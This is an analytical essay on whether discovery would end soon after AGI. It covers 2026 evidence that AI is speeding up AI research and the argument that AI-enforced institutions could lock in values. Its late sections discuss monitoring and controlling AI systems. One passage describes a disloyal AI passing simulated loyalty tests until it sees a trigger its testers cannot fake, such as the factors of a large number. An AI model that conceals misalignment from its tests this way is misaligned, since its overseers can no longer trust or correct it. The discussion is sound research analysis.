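The example relies heavily on the assumption that every tenfold rise in effort is worth the same. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that this is roughly true of many fields. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, set out in more detail in *Areas of endeavour*, requires that problems vary enormously in difficulty and that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a year each, ten that take ten years each and ten that take a hundred. Solving the first ten takes 10 years of work, the next ten 100 and the last ten 1,000, but each group is worth about the same.

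Some evidence fits this pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace, although the resources used to find them have grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the same observation about first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978.

A theory of invention as a search for the best recipe leads to a similar result. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, assumes that the quality of each new recipe is random and that people use only the best one they have found. After *K* recipes, the chance that the next one is the best so far is about 1/*K*, just as any one of *K* days is equally likely to have been the hottest. These chances add up to an average of about 2.3 (ln 10) new records for each tenfold rise in the number of recipes, however good or bad recipes tend to be.

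How much each new record improves on the last depends on how common excellent recipes are. If they are fairly common, each tenfold rise in the number of recipes tried multiplies the best quality by a constant factor, but if they are rarer, it may add only a constant amount. If quality has a maximum, new records still appear but the gains shrink towards zero. For example, engineers could keep setting records for the efficiency of electric motors without reaching 100%.

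Other evidence suggests that returns diminish more slowly. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Price's historical figures for journals and important discoveries imply that discoveries rise with the three-quarters power of research effort, if journals are a fair measure of effort. AI might also choose its experiments better than people do. The post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* examines when thinking harder about what to try next could make returns diminish more slowly than the logarithmic pattern.

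The next table applies these patterns to the same million years of research. In the last row, each tenfold rise in effort closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap to a maximum.

| How progress depends on cumulative effort | Decade's share of further progress |
|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 0.00006% |
| Three-quarters power (Price's figures) | 0.002% |
| Square root (young fields) | 0.08% |
| Logarithm (mature fields) | 47% |
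| Approaches a maximum | over 99.99% |

The share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, even though research effort follows the same path in every row. Price and Rescher may have reached different results partly because they differed on what counts as an important discovery. Minor discoveries keep pace with research effort much better than major ones do, so including them favours Grilo's argument, while counting only major ones favours a short window.

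None of these patterns can reliably predict the distant future. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic pattern to hold only over a reasonable range and to overstate returns near the end of a field. The example applies it across nearly twelve orders of magnitude of research effort, far beyond any data. The 47% figure shows that Grilo's conclusion doesn't follow from the amount of future thinking alone, but it is not a forecast.

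### Whether useful ideas run out

If technological progress has a ceiling, useful ideas must eventually become scarce or stop mattering. Caplan wrote in a 2010 Econlib post that Hanson had repeatedly told him people would discover all useful science and technology within the next million years. Caplan asked whether Hanson would say the same about art. One could answer that science is about truth, which is finite, while art is about creativity. But Caplan suspected that "useful" might be closer to "interesting" than to "true", since people could keep inventing new applications even if they learned no more science.

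Hanson replied that he was claiming only that within a million years innovation will almost have stopped adding to economic growth, as measured by value to creatures like us. He agrees that our descendants will always find new stories, artworks and theorems, because there are too many possibilities to exhaust. But he expects billions of earlier discoveries to be nearly as good as each new one. Someone who can already choose among a billion excellent novels, for example, gains little from one more.

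People might also value a discovery simply for being new. Hanson thinks they would enjoy new discoveries no more than their ancestors enjoyed the previous million, so novelty could not sustain growth. He grants that one could create beings who got ever more value from ever rarer finds, but he doubts that competition would produce them. He thinks humans came to value rare finds because making them showed ability. Ability has limits, and much of the benefit of showing it off comes from other people's loss.

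This is a good answer to Caplan on growth, but it shows only that growth must end by some very distant date. If innovation fades after 900,000 years, most innovation could still come long after AGI.

*Breakthroughs rare and decreasing*, a blog essay, argues that discovery will end earlier in many practical fields. It describes innovation as mostly trying things until one works well, after which further trials are no longer worthwhile. Cups, chairs and pens are already about as good as they need to be. The essay predicts that nothing will replace the Haber-Bosch process for making fertiliser in the foreseeable future, and suggests that silicon may be so well suited to solar cells that nobody needs to look further. It makes an exception for mathematics.

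These examples show that individual products can stabilise quickly, but not that the number of useful products is limited. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Crawford argues from history that people will keep finding new areas of innovation as old ones slow. The blog essay itself allows that a new problem or a change in how people live can set off a new round of trials. It also says that economics is often the main barrier. Engineers know many ways to make titanium, for example, but no alternative can compete with the current method. A field that has stagnated for this reason could advance again if energy or labour became cheaper.

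### More combinations than anyone can test

Most inventions combine older ones, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on this fact. He concluded that people are less likely to run out of potential ideas than to lack the capacity to make them usable.

Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with numbers. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, people gain 49 new ideas and can then test another 6,076 pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then explodes, with 153 million untested pairs by the sixth round. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year, so from then on the capacity to test ideas limits progress.

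Larger combinations are far more numerous. 266 ideas can be combined in about 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office sorts technologies into more than 150,000 detailed classes. Clancy reports that the economist Ajay Agrawal and two co-authors don't expect AI to overcome this problem in the long run, because there would eventually be more combinations than any machine could search. In their model, progress never stops, but it slows as the search gets harder.

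Weitzman's model could strongly support Grilo's argument. If 1% of combinations always worked, a civilisation with constant research effort would make the same number of useful inventions every year, and nearly all of them would come after the surge. But the fixed 1% is only an assumption. Weitzman also considers cases in which ideas become harder to combine, and growth halts in some of them.

A huge number of combinations also doesn't guarantee that any of them is much better than what people already have. Jones recounts that when the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. The answer depends on how quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, people would have to test more than three million combinations, on average, to find one with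 a quality above 5. The best of all 10⁸⁰ would have a quality of only about 19. Nobody could ever test them all, but even the best would be less than four times as good as what people could expect to find in the first few million tests.

Theory and experience let researchers rule out most bad combinations in advance. In Jones's model, people can effectively sort through the possibilities without using any resources, which keeps growth steady. Clancy points out that if exploring each possibility took real resources, progress in that model would slow down. He suspects that the world will eventually become too complicated for people to sort through the possibilities so easily.

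### Deutsch's case for endless progress

The physicist David Deutsch asks whether progress must end in catastrophe or some kind of completion, and answers that it is unbounded. The passage is quoted in The Marginalian's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a piece about Deutsch's book of that name.

Horgan (2025), in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, summarises the argument that people make progress by proposing explanations, criticising and testing them, and replacing them with better ones. On this view, any explanation can be improved because people are fallible. Deutsch therefore doesn't believe in a theory that answers every scientific question, a perfect society or a work of art that nobody could surpass. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, "We shall always be at the beginning of infinity." He also thinks science would continue even if we knew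 all of fundamental physics, because minds and ideas need explanations of their own.

Horgan, a science journalist who argued in a 1996 book that the great age of pure science may be over, is unconvinced. He thinks physics has stalled because taxpayers are reluctant to fund the enormous accelerators that might take it further. An earlier Scientific American blog post, *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, gives Deutsch's hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible as an example of delusional thinking. The objection about cost is weaker for a civilisation with automated factories and thousands of times as much energy.

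A bigger problem with using Deutsch to argue against a short window is that understanding could grow forever even if technology didn't. According to Philosophy Now, he thinks only scientific laws will limit future development. But those laws may be what stops machines from improving. People could find ever deeper explanations of why nothing travels faster than light without building a faster spacecraft.

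Progress can also go on forever and still come mostly at the start. In the example of the surge, progress without a ceiling never ends, yet ten years contain almost as much of it as the next million years. Deutsch claims that progress has no *necessary* end, which leaves open how fast it will be and whether people will choose to continue. Horgan reports that Deutsch believes knowledge scarcely advanced for most of history because societies enforced conformity and suppressed new ideas.

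### Which discoveries could still upset a ruler

Endless discovery in mathematics or art would make Grilo right about discovery in general, but wouldn't necessarily threaten anyone in power. One of Caplan's readers argued that engineers can always design more elegant bridges and mathematicians can always find more beautiful proofs of known results, but neither poses much threat to a government. New art and philosophy can change people's values, but they don't depend on new technology, so they could do this after technological maturity as well as before it.

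The same subject can produce some discoveries that shift the balance of power and others that don't. Most new theorems would leave it alone, but a fast enough method of factoring large numbers would break encryption that governments and banks use. A discovery's effect on the balance of power depends on whether it lets someone do something that their rivals cannot prevent or match.

Hanson's argument about value doesn't settle this question, because a discovery can add almost nothing to people's welfare and still decide a war. If two states have equally good weapons and one finds a flaw in the other's defences, the weapons it already has may be enough to win. The diminishing value of discoveries to consumers is therefore weak evidence that discoveries that could decide a war will run out.

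Physical limits are better evidence, at least for some weapons. Once missiles and lasers are close to the best that physics allows, later improvements will be small, and a large enough stockpile could offset them. Living things and software may remain unpredictable for much longer. Another of Caplan's readers thought people would never fully understand biology, because organisms are so complex and keep evolving. If that is right, an engineered disease could still surprise a government long after missiles had stopped improving.

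Most discoveries overall could therefore lie in the distant future even if nearly all the ones that could overthrow a government came within decades of AGI. In terms of the earlier table, discoveries that shift power might have a ceiling of seven tenfold rises while mathematics and art have none. The ceiling might equally be ten for both groups, in which case rulers could face new threats for another 25,000 years. We can't tell which case is right from the amount of thinking still to come, because the answer depends on the ceiling for discoveries that shift power, and there is no good estimate of it.

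## What has been observed so far, and what forecasters expect

Nobody can yet observe the ceiling on discovery, but the start of a surge should be detectable. It could appear in AI research, other sciences or the technology people use, and not necessarily in all of them at once. By late 2026, the clearest signs were in AI research, where one leading company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AI had also solved several famous problems in mathematics. Laboratory science and everyday technology showed much less sign of a surge.

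### Faster AI research

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

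The published case that progress is accelerating rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At that pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. An earlier estimate of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

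Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic had said in an August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But METR thought that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

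METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this figure is very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR also says it might be overestimating the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

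Public data point the same way but are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. But Understanding AI warned that it was hard to tell how much better Claude Opus 4.6 was than its predecessors because it had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Epoch AI points out that progress can also look faster because companies release models more often.

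The acceleration might also be temporary. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

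### Why more code has not meant equally fast progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

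People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about today's speed-up, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

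METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Among 47 newly recruited programmers, AI cut the time per task by 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. METR thinks AI from late 2025 probably sped up such work, perhaps by much more than 4%, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most may have dropped out of the trial.

Even if a report of a 12-fold gain is accurate, 12 times as much research effort makes progress just over six times as fast in the research equation with λ = 0.75. Doubling the pace takes only 2.5 times as much effort. Either the staff exaggerate or something other than their own work limits research, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

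Figures for code show the same gap. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that by the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If the models are improving only twice as fast, writing code can't be the main limit on progress.

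Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached level 4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached level 5. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings using Slack messages and other internal records. The scale does not measure how much AI speeds up the work.

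Choosing what to try next may be harder to automate than writing code. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its latest model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of changes. Staff also chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed problems in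 training.

An internal index based on 92 tests rose faster after April 2026, by 0.118 points a month instead of 0.091. The monthly rate was 30% higher, but the data are too noisy to rule out chance. An increase of that size would be at the bottom of METR's plausible range for Anthropic, so the two companies' results differ less than the headlines suggest.

In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building new AI was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and insisted that there had been no sudden change. He did not explain how Google uses AI to improve AI, so the interview is much weaker evidence than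 October's figures. The company may have sped up since then, but it has not published measurements showing this.

AI has therefore probably begun to speed up AI research, at least at Anthropic. But one year at double the pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating by itself, which would require *r* to be greater than 1. AI could give research a single large boost, after which the pace would level off.

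### Proofs and experiments

The most striking discoveries so far are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of choices involved. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false choices can satisfy a long list of simple conditions. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

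In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. That same month, on the third day of a run, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a major conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

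One less famous result bears directly on technological ceilings. Engineers use the Fourier transform to split signals such as sound into frequencies, and the standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November, OpenAI proved how many steps are needed in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026). About *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

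So a method that people had used for decades was not the best possible, but within weeks there was almost no improvement left to find. The practical gain is also limited. For a billion data points, log *n* is about 30 (in base 2), so the new method would need about 5.5 times fewer steps if the constant factors were the same, and they may well be worse. This narrow example from computing shows how a short window of progress could close, although in most technologies engineers have no theorem they can use to tell when they have finished.

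Mathematics would probably speed up first whether or not the rest of technology followed. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or regulator's approval, and a computer can check it, so AI can learn from millions of attempts. People who expect a general surge and people who expect slow experiments to hold most fields back both predict early success in mathematics. The 2026 proofs therefore give little reason to favour either view over the other, but they are strong evidence against the more sceptical view that AI cannot make important discoveries.

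Evidence about other sciences comes mostly from surveys of scientists. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half said they used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

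If the estimate of seven hours is accurate, the effect so far is modest. A scientist who does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 21% more productive. With λ = 0.75, a gain of that size across all of science would make progress about 15% faster, whereas a century of progress in a decade needs a tenfold speed-up. If experiments were the bottleneck, we would expect backlogs to grow, as they have. But a longer backlog doesn't mean that scientists test fewer ideas, and AI could help them choose better ones to test. We can't tell from the survey how much either effect matters.

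### Slow adoption outside the AI companies

AI's success in tests has not fully carried over to ordinary work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

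OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in these trials and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This matters for METR's assessment because Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch's. If models with similar scores can differ this much in practice, scores could start growing twice as fast without useful ability doing the same.

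In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, may need new procedures, training and legal rules before it can use a tool that already works. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Crawford makes a similar argument, noting that big past changes such as the move to steam or electric power took decades.

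Adoption figures give this argument some support. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Other figures are growing quickly. Anthropic reported in June that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This revenue is evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, but it doesn't measure whether they are inventing more with it.

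Slow adoption is a stronger objection to sudden social change than to a short window of discovery. AI companies can put their own products to work immediately, as the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. They could make discoveries long before most businesses had reorganised to use them. New technology might then keep disrupting governments for decades after invention had nearly stopped. But a government that wanted a particular weapon might not have to wait for the rest of the economy. Slow adoption would also slow discovery in fields that depend on new laboratories, robots and factories.

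### Forecasts of AI's abilities

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will match or surpass human experts. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published some of the earliest dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a panel of outside experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The Russian article on Google describes interviews by the firm Gladstone AI in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discussed full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its successors with little or no human help.

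| Who gave the forecast | What AI would have to do | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the AI Futures Project's update | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Authors of the AI Futures Project's update | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Outside experts, polled April–May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
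| Superforecasters, polled April–May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Specialists at three AI companies, interviewed by October 2026 | Begin full recursive self-improvement | Within 3–12 months |

Differences in wording explain part of the gap. The panel's milestone requires success in every non-physical occupation, so a single difficult one could delay it for years, while the AI Futures Project allows a few exceptions. But the AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile, as the panel requires, and should make its dates later. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, while the AI Futures Project's date for replacing AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

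Timing probably matters more, because the panel answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's proofs. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Before this update, even its author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. Forecasts that changed this much on new evidence could change again, in either direction. Specialists inside the companies see the most evidence, but they may have joined because they expected rapid progress.

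None of these forecasts covers the time from AGI to technological maturity. The closest are Bostrom's and Cotra's predictions that advanced AI would soon develop even very difficult technologies, but neither is based on a survey or a worked-out estimate. The dispute over when AGI will arrive also has limited bearing on the length of the window. If AGI takes ten years to discover nearly everything, the window is ten years long whether it opens in 2028 or 2050.

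### What a few years of data can test

Researchers could learn a lot about bottlenecks over the next few years. If AI takes over most of the thinking in drug development or materials science but new drugs and materials arrive no faster, experiments or regulation must be holding those fields back. If progress in those fields becomes ten times as fast, a century of progress in a decade will look much more likely. AI might also increase research effort by a factor of millions, which would let economists measure how quickly returns to research diminish across a far wider range of effort than before.

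A ceiling would be much harder to detect. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of possible progress already made, so a civilisation that has made 10% of that progress grows only 10% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. METR's plausible range for the present speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and measurements this rough could easily miss a ceiling until about half of all possible progress had happened.

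Some limits on discovery would be undetectable until a civilisation reached them. In the earlier example of a ten-year surge followed by flat research effort, a civilisation that can make at most seven more tenfold rises reaches its limit 24 years after the surge ends. For those 34 years, its record is identical to that of a civilisation with no limit, so researchers could not tell from the data whether discovery was about to stop or would continue for another million years.

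## How an end to technological change could make lock-in possible

The end of discovery would protect rulers even if they could not tell that it had come. New technology has upset established powers mainly by changing who wins wars and by changing what people believe. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. At technological maturity, there would be no new inventions to do either.

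*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It defines a society as mature once it has made every invention that could cause a large shift in power, even if other discoveries continue. It also lists three causes of instability that would remain after those inventions had been made, each of which would need its own remedy.

| Cause of change | What might remove it |
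|---|---|
| New technology | Technological maturity |
| Foreign intervention | A world government, or defences that no rival can overcome |
| Ageing and death | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI officials that do not age |
| Internal rebellion | AI soldiers, police and officials that stay loyal |

Technological maturity alone removes only the first cause. But the same burst of invention could supply the tools for removing the others, and MacAskill expects AGI to bring many of those tools within years or decades. Rulers could therefore gain new means of keeping control during a short window and then face no new inventions that might undermine it.

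### What Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim

The argument assumes only AGI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Given such AI, people could store detailed values without losing any information. They could then build an AI-run institution that pursued those values faithfully until something outside it intervened. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

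These claims are about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say much less about whether anyone would build an institution that its founders could never change, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a case in which a dominant country or alliance writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. Every military and police robot obeys the constitution and refers disputes to this AGI. The robots also stop anyone from building forces not loyal to it.

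### Storing values in minds

Written rules are a poor way to preserve values because they can't cover every case. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem created by modern technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in minds instead. One method would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Another would be to train an AGI through long conversations with an institution's founders about how to interpret their aims in difficult cases.

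Later officials could then ask the stored mind new questions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

The method would work for many kinds of values. An institution could use it to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons or enforce reverence for a religion. It would not suit the values of people who object to lock-in itself.

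### Keeping the copies exact

A stored mind is a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and computers occasionally flip one by accident. The simplest protection is majority voting, in which a computer stores each bit several times and once a day resets all the copies to the value most of them have.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a probability *p* of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. With three copies, the bit goes wrong only if two flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3*p*². With five copies, three must flip, which has a probability of about 10*p*³. A billion years contain 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, and a petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

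| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit is wrong after a billion years | Wrong bits expected in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.0001 |

The data would turn into noise without voting among the copies, but with five copies, the chance of any error in the petabyte would be about one in 10,000. Engineers also know more efficient codes than plain repetition. Voting can protect calculations too. Several machines perform each step, and the next step uses the most common answer.

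Fires and earthquakes can destroy a whole data centre, so the institution would also need copies in different places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and replaces a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day at least once in a billion years is about 10⁻¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹¹, or 0.04%. With five copies of each bit at each site, the institution would keep 25 copies. That would be a heavy burden if it stored all of a civilisation's data, but a small one if it stored only the minds of a few decision-makers.

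These figures are valid only if sites fail independently. A war or a fault in a shared design could destroy every site at once, in which case multiplying the probabilities would be wrong. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the stored values.

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years, so the argument works only if an AI civilisation would be much hardier than ours. There are good reasons to expect this. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared. Diseases would not affect them. The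 Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in one to two billion years, but the institution could move to other stars before then.

### Whether a system that learns would keep its values

An AI's values could change even if they are stored perfectly, because an AI that runs an institution has to learn. People change their values as they age, come under social pressure or hear new arguments. If an AI's goals are mixed in with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, new knowledge could change them too. Its concepts might also shift. For example, an AI told to protect every person would have to decide whether a copied mind counts as a person.

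Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could stay stable even if individual AI systems drifted. For an important decision, it could start up the original version of an AI, which has had no chance to drift, and give it only the information it needs to judge the case. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the question. For routine work, it could regularly reset its systems to a state it had already tested. A system that needed years of experience could work under supervisors who knew less about the task but could block a catastrophic action.

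Voting corrects errors less reliably among copies of a mind than among bits, because the copies tend to think alike. If each of 101 copies had an independent 10% chance of accepting a corrupting argument, a majority would almost never accept it. But an argument that persuades one copy may persuade all 101, making the vote unanimous.

The institution could check for corruption by comparing the informed copies' decision with the views of less-informed versions. Strong disagreement would be a warning, though the institution couldn't tell from it whether the informed copies had been corrupted or had learned something important. A very conservative institution could refuse to expose its systems to troubling ideas at all. It could even halt philosophy, or all technological progress. Halting technology too early might prevent the institution from leaving Earth before the Sun destroys the planet.

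The institution could also test a system's loyalty by placing it in thousands of simulated crises. But a disloyal system might behave well until it received a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which the system could check by multiplying them but the testers might be unable to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system more closely whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could have tested. They also hope that supervisors could read a system's intentions directly from its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote great resources to this could eventually develop highly transparent AGI.

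All of this assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend. How to do this is the alignment problem, which remains unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of it, because the AI needs to be only about as capable as a human, and an institution without rivals could use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. If people build AGI without solving the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI with unintended goals to end up ruling, which would also end human politics as we know it.

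### Loyal enforcement

A rebellion can succeed because soldiers and officials join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. A government with loyal AI would no longer depend on human supporters, so it would not fall if they deserted it. A strike would not harm it either if machines also produced its energy and goods. To win by force, rebels would have to be nearly as strong as the government, and a government with far more AI workers than subjects could prevent that.

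Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a separate AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough chips to match the computing power of a human brain cost very roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. They report that the price of computing has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. A 100-fold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year, less than a tenth of today's output, and AGI would probably make the world much richer.

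They doubt that anything so extreme would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from acquiring very destructive weapons or leaving to found rival societies in unclaimed parts of space. Most ideas could circulate freely, because subjects who disliked the government would have no way to overthrow it. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage in a world of many governments might be disastrous in a centralised one.

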